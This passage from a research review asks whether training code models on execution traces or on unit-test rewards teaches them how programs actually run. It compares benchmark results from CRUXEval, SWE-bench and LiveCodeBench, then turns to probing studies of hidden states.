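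By this standard, Wu and colleagues' model meets the representation criterion for chains of assignments, except where it uses the first-line shortcut. The Karel model has passed only the first half of the test. Testing the second half would require replacing its encoding of the robot's position while it is writing a program and checking whether its next commands suit the new position.

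## Does training on execution traces teach a model how programs run?

The Karel model was trained only on the grids at the start and end of each run. Code World Model and several similar systems are also trained on the states in between, with far more examples, drawn from ordinary Python programs. Their developers have often trained a second model without the traces for comparison. Traces make models much better at predicting what a short program returns, but help much less with writing or repairing code.

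### How a run becomes text

To trace the summing program, we first put it in a function:

```
def total(n):
    s = 0
    while n != 0:
        s = s + n
        n = n - 1
    return s
```

Python can call a recording function whenever a run enters a function, reaches a new line, returns or raises an exception. In the format that *CWM* describes, each of these events becomes a frame, which usually contains the local variables as they stand before a line runs, followed by the line itself. The call `total(3)` produces 14 frames. Here are the first six and the last two, with ".." for a value that hasn't changed:

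| Frame | Event | Local variables | Source line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | call | n: "3" | `def total(n):` |
| 2 | line | n: ".." | `s = 0` |
| 3 | line | n: "..", s: "0" | `while n != 0:` |
| 4 | line | n: "..", s: ".." | `s = s + n` |
| 5 | line | n: "..", s: "3" | `n = n - 1` |
| 6 | line | n: "2", s: ".." | `while n != 0:` |
| 13 | line | n: "..", s: ".." | `return s` |
| 14 | return | returned value: "6" | `return s` |

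The training document consists of the source code followed by the frames, with special markers between the parts. Much of it is easy to predict, because the model can copy the source lines from the code above. After the input, the run contains only eight explicit values. To write "3" for s in frame 5, the model has to find the latest values of s and n, which are in frames 3 and 1, and add them. It also has to predict which line comes next. After frame 12, where n has reached 0, the next line is `return s` rather than another pass through the loop.

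In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) compare three other trace layouts for their method, Execution Tuning. A full scratchpad repeats every variable at every step, while a compact one lists only the changes. A "dynamic" scratchpad shows the model only the current state, from which it predicts the next. That state must include some information that Python's list of local variables leaves out. In a loop over `('a', 'b', 'a')`, for example, the value `'a'` could come from the first pass or the last, so the state also needs a count of the passes.

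SemCoder, a 2024 system, learned from plain-English descriptions of program runs. The models in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* respond to debugger commands and can jump to a later line without writing the states in between. They also learn to work backwards from a state to one that could have preceded it.

### Meta's Code World Model

Code World Model has 32 billion weights. Meta first trained it on 8 trillion tokens of general text, about 30% of it code. Meta added the traces in a second stage, called mid-training, which used 5 trillion tokens. Besides the 120 million traced functions, the traces included runs of programming-contest solutions and of unit tests from more than 21,000 software repositories, along with 75 million traces that another model had rewritten as prose. Mid-training also used the ForagerAgent dataset, three million recorded sessions in which software agents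 tried to repair or complete code. Traces and agent sessions together made up 30% of the mid-training data. Meta then fine-tuned the model on instructions and worked solutions, and afterward used reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics.

The finished model resolved 53.9% of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt at each. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, it scored 68.6%, compared with 65.7% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size. These scores are weak evidence about the effect of the traces, because the two models also differ in almost every other way.

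CRUXEval, a 2024 benchmark, addresses the question more directly. It contains 800 short Python functions, each with an input and its output. In output prediction, the model sees the function and the input and has to give the return value. In input prediction, it sees the function and the output and has to find an input that produces it. The benchmark excludes arithmetic by design, and most runs execute only about ten lines. It therefore tests the behaviour criterion narrowly, on unfamiliar but very short programs.

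How well Code World Model predicts outputs depends on what it may write first:

| What the model writes | Before reinforcement learning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer, to an ordinary question | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Only the answer, in trace format | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| A full trace, then the answer | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning in prose, then the answer | 83.3% | 94.3% |

The full traces are also accurate in detail, with 96.9% of the predicted states on CRUXEval matching the real ones exactly. But a single wrong value can make the final answer wrong. In one example from *CWM*, a function should return `'hosu'`, but the model wrote 1 instead of 0 for an index on the first line and ended with `'osu'`. It got the same function right when it reasoned in prose.

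### Output prediction with and without traces

To isolate the effect of traces, Meta's team trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on 6 trillion tokens. They then continued training it separately on different mixtures of data, for another trillion tokens each. Adding traces to a mixture that already contained GitHub pull requests raised output prediction accuracy on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%.

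Armengol-Estapé and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B, an older Meta model, and ran about 300,000 Python functions on about six automatically generated inputs each. Their control is unusually informative because it also uses execution feedback, training the model to predict the return value directly. This raised the score from 37.8% to 49.3%, while training on compact traces raised it to 79.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the intermediate states.

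*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* compares versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that went through the same kind of fine-tuning on solved programming and mathematics problems, with and without prose explanations of traces. Here are the results of all three comparisons:

| Source | Model | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CWM* | 8B test model | 44.6% | 73.9% |
| Armengol-Estapé and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3% | 79.7% |
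| *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* | Qwen2.5 3B | 37.5% | 68.0% |
| *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* | Qwen2.5 7B | 48.5% | 75.5% |

The gains are all between 27 and 31 points, although the developers used different models and trace formats. After text-only training, models evidently still have a lot to learn about how even short functions run.

The comparison in Execution Tuning has a weakness, though, because the model trained on traces also writes out the steps when it answers, while the control has to answer at once. Some of the trace-trained model's advantage may come from this extra computation. A fairer comparison would have let both models write out their steps and varied only the training.

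Longer runs provide better evidence that models learn a procedure. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested functions whose running time depends on the input, and renamed each one `f` so the name gave no hint. One function counted the steps of the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers, triples odd ones and adds one, and stops at 1. The model trained to answer directly got four of nine inputs right, all of them small. The model with a dynamic scratchpad got eight right. It also got eight of nine right on a binary counter, and for the largest input it made 14,055 correct predictions in a row. A model that had only memorized answers would be very unlikely to do that.

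The results depended heavily on the scratchpad's layout. On the Collatz function, the model with a full scratchpad did no better than the one that answered directly, because the history in its scratchpad kept growing. The dynamic scratchpad did better there, but on short CRUXEval functions the full scratchpad scored higher, at 78.7% compared with 73.3%.

### Strings, tokens and lost places

*Debugging code world models* tests Code World Model in trace mode, where it predicted 85.0% of CRUXEval outputs correctly, slightly below Meta's own figure. Nearly all the failures were wrong answers, and the model ran out of space in only 0.8% of cases. Strings accounted for 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers.

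A follow-up experiment nested simple functions inside one another, so that each worked on the result of the one before. For seven kinds of data other than strings, including lists, sets and numbers, the model got every program right at a depth of five. That is 70 programs in all but only ten of each kind, and ten out of ten is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The string results are based on 100 programs per depth:

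| Nested string functions | Correct |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 5 | 25% |

The experiment used only string functions that the model handled well individually, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If every call in a chain were equally reliable, the model would get five in a row right about 79% of the time. It actually does so 25% of the time, so something about the chain makes the later steps harder.

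The paper attributes the errors to tokenization. The string `-.` is a single token when it stands alone, but inside `a-.-.b` the tokenizer groups the characters as `a`, `-`, `.-`, `.` and `b`, so the token for `-.` never appears. To split the string at `-.`, the model has to know which characters each token contains. Each string function can also change how the characters are grouped, which would explain why errors accumulate when functions are chained.

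Execution Tuning found similar failures on CRUXEval, where most of its models' mistakes involved finding a position in a string or basic string operations. This supports the claim that strings are hard, but it isn't independent evidence about tokenization, because its models and Code World Model both use the Llama 3 family's tokenizer. The two groups of functions in the nesting experiment also aren't matched for difficulty, since a Boolean has only two possible values while a string can grow with every step. A direct test of tokenization would train the same model with one token per character.

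Rewriting the failed programs to show more intermediate values, sometimes character by character, helped only a little. It raised the CRUXEval score to 90.4%, but the score for five nested string functions rose only from 25% to 28%. So hidden intermediate values explain some of the errors, but far from all.

If tokenization is the cause, the model might have learned the rule for splitting a string but fail to apply it because tokens obscure the individual characters. That would be a more limited fault than not having learned what splitting means. The behaviour criterion treats both faults the same, though, because the answers are wrong either way.

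Models also often fail on long runs because they write down the wrong next line of the program. In a second experiment, each line rearranged the values of five variables, as in `a, b, c, d, e = b, a, e, c, d`, and the model had to trace up to 128 such lines. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64. Most of the errors began with a wrong line, which made all the later states wrong too. When the experimenter supplied the correct line at every step, the model still had the right values after 128 steps in 90% of cases, or less than one wrong update per thousand.

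A model that loses its place among many similar lines has lost track of part of the program state, because the state includes the current position. This could also be called a copying error, since a program without loops or branches runs its lines in the order they appear. The 90% figure shows that the model applies assignments very reliably when something else keeps track of the position. The assignments are also easy to apply, because they only move existing values around and never compute new ones.

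### Writing, repairing and judging code

If trace training taught models what programs mean in a general way, we would expect it to help with other tasks too. Meta's comparison of data mixtures is discouraging on this point:

| Mid-training data | Output prediction | Input prediction | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither traces nor pull requests | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
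| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Training on traces improved input prediction by 5.7 points, which is some evidence of transfer, but it made no difference to fixing real software. Training on the agent sessions did help with fixing software, but those sessions closely resemble the test and show the model what to do as well as what happens next.

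Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also mixed traces into ordinary fine-tuning on code. Their best mixture brought slight gains on two sets of short programming tasks and a gain of 1.2 points on school mathematics problems, but they report no conclusive improvement in coding. *CWM* nevertheless cites their work as evidence that tracing improves code generation in general. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also found that training on output prediction slightly lowered accuracy on input prediction, from 42.9% to 41.1%, and that training on input prediction lowered accuracy on output prediction. Someone who understood what a program computes should be able to use that knowledge to predict both inputs and outputs.

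Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, tested transfer more systematically. They fine-tuned three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters on examples of buggy code and its repair. They trained one version of each model on the examples alone, and the others on the examples plus a description of the code's execution in one of five formats, including NExT's inline comments and SemCoder's prose. They then trained every version further on the tasks it would be tested on.

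The differences were small. On repair, the SemCoder format scored 0.3 to 1.3 points higher than the version without traces, while the other formats mostly made no difference or lowered scores. Output prediction on CRUXEval rose by 0.7 to 4 points with the best format for each model and fell by 1.2 to 2.4 points with NExT's format. The traces were used to explain bugs rather than to train the model to predict a run, which may be why the gains were so far below 30 points.

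Wang and colleagues conclude that traces have limited usefulness, partly because models trained without them scored best in seven of nine comparisons on writing code. But the models they count as trained without traces include some that had no fine-tuning and some that never saw the repair data. Training on the repair data with traces in the SemCoder format gave better results than training on the same data without traces in eight of the nine cases, and the average gain across all nine was about two points.

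Even this modest advantage may not show better understanding. Llama 3.1 solved 27.3% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems before fine-tuning. After training that included the repair examples, it solved 8.4% when the training data had no traces and 14.7% when it had traces in SemCoder's format. The traces appear to have limited the damage from the rest of the training. *Debugging code world models* also cites an experiment in which adding traces to human-written functions made models worse, possibly because the models learned the format of traces rather than how code runs.

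A finite trace can't show that a program never ends. The call `total(-3)`, for example, never produces a last frame. Meta tested whether models could tell if a program always ends, using 230 small programs, half of which do. With reasoning, Code World Model and Qwen3-32B both got 94% right. Without reasoning, Code World Model got 37% and Qwen got 49%, both less than the 50% they would have got by saying that every program ends. Code World Model's training on traces gave it no visible advantage on this test, but the two models are too different for this to be a controlled comparison.

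### Traces that cover every input

An ordinary trace records one run on one input. Symbolic execution leaves the input unspecified and records the conditions under which each path is taken, so its traces are closer to proofs about the program than to examples of its behaviour. For the summing loop, symbolic execution starts with n = N and splits at the first test. If N is 0, the loop ends with s = 0. Otherwise s becomes N, n becomes N − 1, and the next test splits the run again.

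In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 3,208 symbolic execution traces of C programs. In each trace, the symbolic execution tool had proved that the program contains a bug that occurs on every possible input. One control model was trained on the same C files without the traces. The test used 500 other C programs and five kinds of property, such as always ending or never misusing memory. The property held in half the cases.

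| Training | Reasoning before the answer | Correct when the property holds | Correct when it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 90.7% | 49.4% | 70.1% |
| C files only | no | 87.4% | 40.2% | 63.8% |
| Bug traces | no | 80.0% | 56.7% | 68.4% |
| None | yes | 85.4% | 48.0% | 66.7% |
| Bug traces | yes | 78.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |

Training on traces beats training on the same files without them by about 4.5 points, so the benefit isn't just from seeing more C. But a model that answers without reasoning first still does slightly worse after this training than before it. The average rises above the untrained model's only with reasoning, and then by 2.7 points. Bayer and colleagues emphasise a much larger gain of 17.9 points, but that is for detecting failures.

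A model trained only on text about bugs may simply report more of them. This would raise its score on properties that fail and lower it on properties that hold, as happens with the model that answers at once. But this tendency can't fully explain the results for the model that reasons first. About 13% of that model's answers ran out of space before reaching a verdict, and Bayer and colleagues counted these as wrong. Among its completed answers, it did about as well as the untrained model answering at once on properties that hold (90.8% against 91.2%) and much better on properties that fail (77.1% against 50.8%).

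The improvement also extends to properties that the tool never checked. When both models could reason, the trained one detected 24 percentage points more of the data races, which are errors where parts of a program interfere with each other's data. Its accuracy on programs without data races barely fell, so this looks like real transfer. The apparent gain on termination is less convincing, because the trained model recognised 12 points more of the programs that can run forever but did 11.5 points worse on programs that always end.

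Two other results make it hard to say what the model learned. Training on all 34,495 available traces, most of which showed no definite bug, lowered failure detection to 39.9%. When the researchers removed the web-page formatting from the bug traces, the model with reasoning found only 33.2% of failures, largely because 45% of its answers ended without a verdict. Bayer and colleagues attribute the gains to the meaning of the traces, but removing the formatting should leave most of that meaning intact.

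### Using predictions to check code

A model may be good at predicting what a program will do when run but not use this ability when it writes code. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* therefore has the model write several solutions to a contest problem, predict what each will print on the example tests, and submit the one predicted to pass the most tests. Choosing a solution this way, without running any code, improved the model's results by 2 to 8 points over submitting a single solution.

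In a second version, the model uses its own predictions to revise one solution repeatedly. A Code World Model trained further to do this solved 63.2% of the problems in one contest set, compared with 60.8% for one trained only to write solutions. A model trained and tested with real results instead of predictions solved 65.3%. These comparisons vary the reinforcement learning but not the traces, so they don't show how much the traces contributed.

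Meta's released Code World Model, which had already trained on all those traces, lost 4.8 points on one set of problems and 7.4 on another when it followed the same procedure without the extra training. It often mispredicted the outputs and ignored the feedback. Learning to write traces evidently didn't teach the model to check its own programs that way.

### Written states and internal ones

Judged by the behaviour criterion, training on traces brings a large and repeatable improvement. Models correctly predict the outputs of unfamiliar functions much more often, and some can follow runs of thousands of steps. The improvement is smaller for strings, and there is little evidence of it on questions that no single run can answer. It also depends heavily on letting the model write down the intermediate states.

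A written trace stores much of what the model would otherwise have to remember. To fill in s for the second pass of `total(3)`, the model only has to add the 3 and the 2 already in the text, and afterwards it can read the 5 from there too. It never has to keep the program state in its hidden states for longer than a step. *Debugging code world models* similarly attributes the model's accuracy over 128 steps to having the full state written out each time.

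Performance drops sharply without the written steps. In trace format, Code World Model scores 87.7% on CRUXEval when it writes out the steps and 58.1% when it must give the return value at once. When Armengol-Estapé and colleagues made compact traces a tenth of their fine-tuning data, output prediction rose only from 36.4% to 38.8%. Scores that low suggest the model was answering without a trace. Fine-tuning on direct answers raised the score to 41.8%.

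Models can trace a program without writing down every step. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained one to jump up to ten lines ahead and let it choose the jumps it was most confident about. It averaged 2.9 steps per function instead of 8.3 and got 60.8% right, compared with 73.3% for the model that went line by line and 49.3% for the one that answered directly. The larger neural debugger, with 32 billion weights, predicts the next state correctly more than 90% of the time, even for commands that skip ahead. To make such jumps, a model must either recognise a shortcut or work out the effect of several lines without writing down the states in between.

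Changing a written trace could show whether the model relies on it. Suppose we replace the 3 in frame 5 of `total(3)` with a 4 and let the model continue. If it uses the written value, s should become 6 and then 7. If it still returns 6, it got the answer another way, perhaps by recognising a sum. But returning 7 would show only that the model uses the state in the text. The representation criterion requires an encoding in the hidden states, and the best place to look for one is in a model that has to answer without writing a trace.

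## Does rewarding a model for passing tests teach it what programs do?

A trace records every step of a run, while a test suite reports only whether some outputs were right. Suppose the tests for `total` check that it returns 0, 1 and 6 for inputs of 0, 1 and 3. This program passes all three:

```
def total(n):
    if n == 0:
        return 0
    s = 1
    while n != 0:
        s = s * n
        n = n - 1
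    return s
```

The program multiplies the numbers instead of adding them, but it still passes the tests because 1 × 2 × 3 equals 1 + 2 + 3. For an input of 2 it returns 2 instead of 3, and for 4 it returns 24 instead of 10. Under GRPO with these tests, it would get the same advantage as a correct program.

A test with an input of 2 would catch this mistake, but no finite suite catches every wrong program. For any whole number k, the function

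$$f_k(n)=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}+k\,n(n-1)(n-3)$$

is right for 0, 1 and 3, because the added term is zero there. Unless k is 0, it is wrong for every other input. If we add more tests, we can add a factor for each of them and get a new family of wrong functions that pass. This is Kripke's quaddition again, with the test suite in place of the sums someone has already done.

Giving partial credit for each test passed doesn't help much. With a fourth test for an input of 10, the multiplying program passes three of the four. The summing loop with its two lines swapped passes only one, although swapping them back would make it correct. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares partial credit with all-or-nothing rewards on several models and finds no consistent benefit. According to the paper, this is because the share of tests passed is a poor measure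 of progress towards a fully correct program.

Still, a model trains on many problems. The multiplying program earns no reward on the next task, and learning a separate trick for each of thousands of tasks would take a lot of capacity. Being able to work out what a draft program does would help with nearly all of them. So a general grasp of execution might be the most efficient way to earn reward, even though no single test suite requires it. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same kind of argument about Othello-GPT.

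Other general habits also raise the pass rate, such as recalling standard algorithms more reliably or making fewer syntax errors. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares a reward for running correctly with a reward from static checking, which analyses code without running it. Static checking gave better results on three of four models. The execution reward did best on the fourth, Qwen2.5-Coder, raising its score on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, from 88.4% to 91.5%. At least some of the benefit of this kind of training evidently doesn't depend on running the code.

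### Training on tests that accept wrong programs

If test rewards teach a model what programs do, then more thorough tests should teach it more. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes an experiment on this with a preregistered main analysis, meaning that the method and success criterion were recorded before the results existed. The experiment used GRPO to train two copies of a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 1.5 billion weights on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate, automatically generated set of about 105 per task. Each version ran five times, for 400 training steps.

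The copy trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on 292 new tasks, all graded with the larger kind of test suite. The 90% confidence interval, −0.42 to 0.74 points, is well inside the preregistered margin of 1.5 points.

The weak tests rewarded some wrong programs. The copy trained on them received 8.37 points more reward than the other, and throughout training roughly 15% of its rewarded attempts failed the stricter tests. An audit of all 2,821 of these attempts found that 47.6% were wrong programs. Most of the others failed for reasons like faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. In about one in eight of the groups where any attempt passed the weak tests, all the passing attempts failed the stricter ones, so only those attempts received positive advantage.

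According to the paper, this did so little harm because training selected errors the model was already making and didn't teach it new ones. Before this training, models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs on most of the tasks checked, and the share of such errors among rewarded attempts didn't grow. On the task with the most of these errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model wasn't settling on one exploit. The share didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, though for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise.

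This is decent evidence that weak tests don't quickly teach a small model false ideas about code, but much weaker evidence that the model learns true ones despite them. Both copies improved by less than three points on new tasks, so neither had learned much that better tests could have improved on. We would also expect a tiny gap if test rewards mostly made the model's existing abilities more reliable. The stricter suites had about 34 times as many tests and constrained each function far more tightly, yet the model learned hardly anything extra from them.

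The result may not hold for larger models, longer training or harder problems. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports that tests better at catching subtle bugs considerably improve what models learn from competition problems. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) finds that more diverse tests are associated with better results for Qwen3-32B, a model about twenty times the size of the one above. But its method also used a more finely graded reward, so the tests may not explain all of the improvement.

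### Do rewarded models get better at tracing?

We can also check directly whether training on test results makes a model better at working out what code does. *CODERL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave models a function and an input and asked for the return value and the final value of each listed variable. The models could reason in writing first, and an answer counted only if every value was right. Ordinary GRPO training on test results, using a pool of 27,000 programming problems, improved on the original 7-billion-parameter model by only about 4%.

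Their own method, CodeRL+, adds a second kind of exercise made from the model's failures. When one of the model's programs runs without crashing but gives a wrong answer, the training system records the final values of its simple variables, such as numbers and strings. It then shows the model the program, the input and the variable names, and asks for those values. The exercises make up 40% of each training batch. The reward is the share of variables that the model gets right:

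$$R=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{v}=v^{*}\big]$$

V is the set of variables, v̂ is a variable's predicted final value, v* is its real final value, and the bracket equals 1 if the two values match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model has written the swapped version of the summing loop. Starting from n = 3, the real final values are n = 0 and s = 3. If the model predicts n = 0 and s = 6, which a correct program would produce, its reward is 1/2. To get the full reward, it has to work out what its program actually does, including the mistake.

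Jiang and colleagues define a program's execution semantics as its whole sequence of states, but they reward only final values because a loop can produce an enormous number of states. A model could therefore earn the full reward on this loop by recognising that it computes n(n−1)/2, without tracing any of its iterations.

The CodeRL+ paper compares three models before reinforcement learning, after ordinary training on tests, and after CodeRL+. The code-writing score is the average over three benchmarks, and a separate test measures output prediction.

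| Model | Training | Code writing | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | None | 57.8% | 60.8% |
| | Tests only | 60.9% | 66.0% |
| | CodeRL+ | 63.7% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 30.9% | 40.7% |
| | Tests only | 30.9% | 26.9% |
| | CodeRL+ | 42.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | None | 33.5% | 31.1% |
| | Tests only | 33.5% | 28.0% |
| | CodeRL+ | 43.4% | 34.9% |

Training on test rewards alone improved output prediction by 5.2 points on one model and made it worse on the other two. Those two didn't get better at writing code on average either, so their training may have gone badly. But even the results from the model on which training worked give little support to the argument that understanding execution is the easiest way to get reward.

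CodeRL+ does better than test-only training in every row, but the pattern of gains is odd if better tracing is supposed to produce better code. On the larger Qwen model, it leads by 19 points on output prediction and 2.8 on code writing. On Llama, output prediction ends up almost exactly where it started, while code writing gains 11.2 points. Perhaps the exercises helped Llama mainly by keeping its training stable, since Jiang and colleagues note that GRPO by itself sometimes made this model worse. A model can also become much better at predicting what code returns without getting better at writing it. CodeReasoner, an earlier system also in the comparison, was built on the same 7-billion-weight Qwen model and trained to predict inputs and outputs. It reached 78.5% on output prediction, but its code writing stayed at 57.7%.

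Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. Results got worse when the exercises used correct programs as well as failed ones, apparently because many of the correct ones were too easy. Results also got worse when the exercises were prepared in advance instead of drawn from the model's latest attempts. Asking only about inputs and outputs, and not about the variables in between, lowered performance on every task.

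Another experiment points the same way. In *ExecVerify* (2026), a 7-billion-weight model trained only on unit tests averaged 53.9% on code-writing benchmarks. A version that had first learned to predict inputs and outputs reached 54.9%. When the preparation instead included questions about control flow and variable values, the average rose to 57.1%. The benefit is modest, but it comes from information about the run that a pass or a fail leaves out. (Jiang and colleagues also probed their models' hidden states, which bears on the representation criterion.)

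### Learning to use the results of a run

Models trained with RLEF can revise a program after seeing which public tests it failed. Gehring and colleagues trained two Llama 3.1 models this way on about 12,700 programming-contest problems. The table shows how many of the test problems each model solved with three independent attempts and with three attempts that could build on feedback.

| Model | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
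|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 8B, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| 70B, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, feedback barely helped either model, and both often resubmitted the same program after feedback showed that it had failed. After training, feedback helped both much more. The smaller model improved only when it had feedback, and its score with independent attempts fell.

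One of the training paper's examples, from the 70B model, shows what these corrections look like. The problem asks for the largest remainder from dividing one whole number by another, both within a given range. For the range from 8 to 26, the answer is 12, the remainder of 26 divided by 14. The model's first program used half of the upper limit and printed 13. Given the error, the model wrote a program that tried every divisor, which was too slow. Its third program used a formula again, but divided by one more than half of the upper limit, and passed.

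A model could also improve over several attempts just by trying different programs, without using the content of the feedback. To test this, Gehring and colleagues replaced the real feedback with messages about a wrong solution to an unrelated problem. The trained models then repaired far fewer of their errors, and the drop was larger when they had more attempts, so the content does matter. However, the chance that at least one of ten final solutions was correct fell only slightly, which suggests that the models partly fall back on trying a variety of plausible programs.

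Gehring and colleagues also trained an 8B model without showing it any feedback between attempts, and the reward alone did very little for it. The model solved 10.9% of the test problems, compared with 10.5% before training and 16.0% with feedback. The comparison is imperfect because the model without feedback always had to make three attempts, even if an earlier one had passed the public tests.

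This is progress on one part of the inference criterion, since the models learn to abandon a program when a run contradicts it. It is weaker evidence that they know what their programs do. A message that the program printed 13 where the test expected 12 gives the model the output it would otherwise have had to work out. RLEF teaches a model to use an interpreter well, but a model can do that and still be poor at predicting what the interpreter will print.

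### Solving problems and judging solutions

A programmer who understands what `total` should do can also think of a test that exposes the multiplying version. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix code and to write tests, and measured the two skills separately. Their agent is built on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. For each real software issue, it writes a patch and a test that should accept correct patches and reject wrong ones.

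To see which rewards improve which skill, they started several training runs from the same fine-tuned model, with the same issues and the same amount of training. One run rewarded only correct patches. Another also rewarded tests for rejecting wrong patches, including deliberately broken variants of the agent's own patch. The full method gave extra credit to the individual checks that caught a wrong variant. The middle column gives the share of 270 new issues solved on the first attempt. The last column gives the tests' precision, the share of accepted patches that were correct.

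| Reward | Issues solved | Precision of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Correct patches and discriminating tests | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Full method | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Rewarding correct patches achieved more than half of the full method's improvement in solving issues but only about a ninth of its improvement in precision. The difference was less extreme when every model judged the same set of right and wrong patches. Rewarding correct patches raised balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on right and wrong patches, from 72.5% to 76.0%, while the full method reached 83.7%. So learning to solve problems improves judgement a little, but most of the improvement comes from rewarding judgement itself.

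The gains from the two skills also add up, with no sign that either skill depends on the other. When Mohsin and colleagues had the original model write patches and the fully trained model judge them, the share of issues solved rose from 31.9% to 36.5%. Using the trained model only to write patches gave 38.5%, and using it for both gave 43.0%. That combined gain of 11.1 percentage points nearly equals the sum of the separate gains, 4.6 and 6.6 points.

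In the other experiments too, rewarding models for passing tests taught them little about judging code. Jiang and colleagues found that the larger Qwen model scored 48.4% at saying what a described program *should* return after training on test rewards, compared with 48.8% before. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* looks at the probability two small models assigned to their own programs that passed the tests. This probability separated correct programs from wrongly accepted ones barely better than chance, and training on tests hardly changed that. This is unsurprising, since correct and wrongly accepted programs received the same reward.

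Some of the improvement in the tests written by Mohsin and colleagues' agent may reflect little more than a habit of writing assertions. Before reinforcement learning, the agent's typical test contained no assertions, so it could detect a crash but not a wrong value. Afterwards, the typical test contained eleven. But the habit alone wouldn't tell the model which values to assert, and the trained model's tests also did better on errors unlike those in training. They rejected 91% of wrong patches made with kinds of changes seen in training, up from 80% for the starting model, and 74% of wrong repairs written by other systems, up from 62%.

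## Does execution training change what large code models represent?

Training on traces makes models much better at predicting what short programs return, while training on test results has little or no such effect. It is harder to tell whether the hidden states also change, because a probe may read program state that the model never uses, and state that the model does use could have been there before execution training. Researchers have found that the results of short computations can be read from the hidden states of large code models, and have some evidence that the models use them, but they have hardly tested whether execution training makes a difference.

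### Readable answers and usable answers

*From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on short Python programs whose answer is always a single digit. Each prompt is a program followed by an unfinished comment such as `# The value of result is "`. The model must give the digit immediately, so it can't write out a trace. All the measurements use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer.

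At every layer, Chen and colleagues ask two things about this hidden state. A linear probe tests whether the right digit is readable. To test whether the digit is also usable by the model, they move the hidden state into a prompt without the code:

1. They run the model on the full prompt and save the last token's hidden state after, say, layer 15.
2. They start a second run on a prompt that contains only the unfinished comment.
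3. After layer 15 of the second run, they replace the last token's hidden state with the saved one.
4. They let the remaining layers finish and check which digit the model favours.

The later layers have no access to the program in the second run, so any information about the answer has to come from the transplanted state. The bare comment already biases the model toward the digit 1, and Chen and colleagues subtract this bias from the result.

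In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the probe first reads the right digit an average of 10.7 layers before both tests first succeed. Across the 16 models, this gap ranges from 24% to 42% of the network's depth. In these layers, a probe can find an answer that the remaining layers can't yet turn into output.

The size of the gap depends partly on how Chen and colleagues define it. The later landmark requires both the transplant and the probe to succeed, so it can never come before the earlier one, the probe's first success. When the two methods are compared separately, the probe succeeded first, or at the same layer as the transplant, in only 74% of programs. The probe's first success may also come too early to reflect a finished computation. For loops, it comes on average 12% of the way through the network, which would be the third or fourth of 28 layers. The model has probably not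 computed the loop's result by then, and the probe may be predicting it from the digits in the program. The gap is still about ten layers when the probe must be correct at three layers in a row. That rules out isolated chance successes, but a probe could also make the same correct prediction from the digits at several layers in a row.

### Putting an answer back

Some correct answers become usable at one layer but are lost in later ones. On programs with several steps of arithmetic, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed both tests at some layer but still gave the wrong digit in about 36% of cases. Chen and colleagues took the hidden state from the first layer where both tests succeeded and mixed it with the state two layers later, weighting them 30% and 70%. This corrected an average of 48% of such errors across six kinds of program. It also made between 4% and 40% of correct answers wrong, depending on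 the kind of program.

In other programs, the probe could read the answer at some layer, but the two tests never succeeded together. Blending the first readable state into a layer near the end corrected 22% to 38% of the wrong answers in one group of these programs, and at least 84% of previously right answers stayed right after the same change. This suggests the readable information can influence the output. But neither experiment includes a comparison with a state from an unrelated program, so some wrong answers might have changed to the right digit after any disturbance of that size.

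The transplant test can also miss answers that the model can use. When the two tests never succeeded together, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still gave the right digit 17.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. In an ordinary run, the model can use the code and the hidden states for earlier tokens, but the transplant removes access to both. Wu and colleagues' small model stored variables' values in such earlier hidden states, at the lines that assigned them.

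### One computation written in two ways

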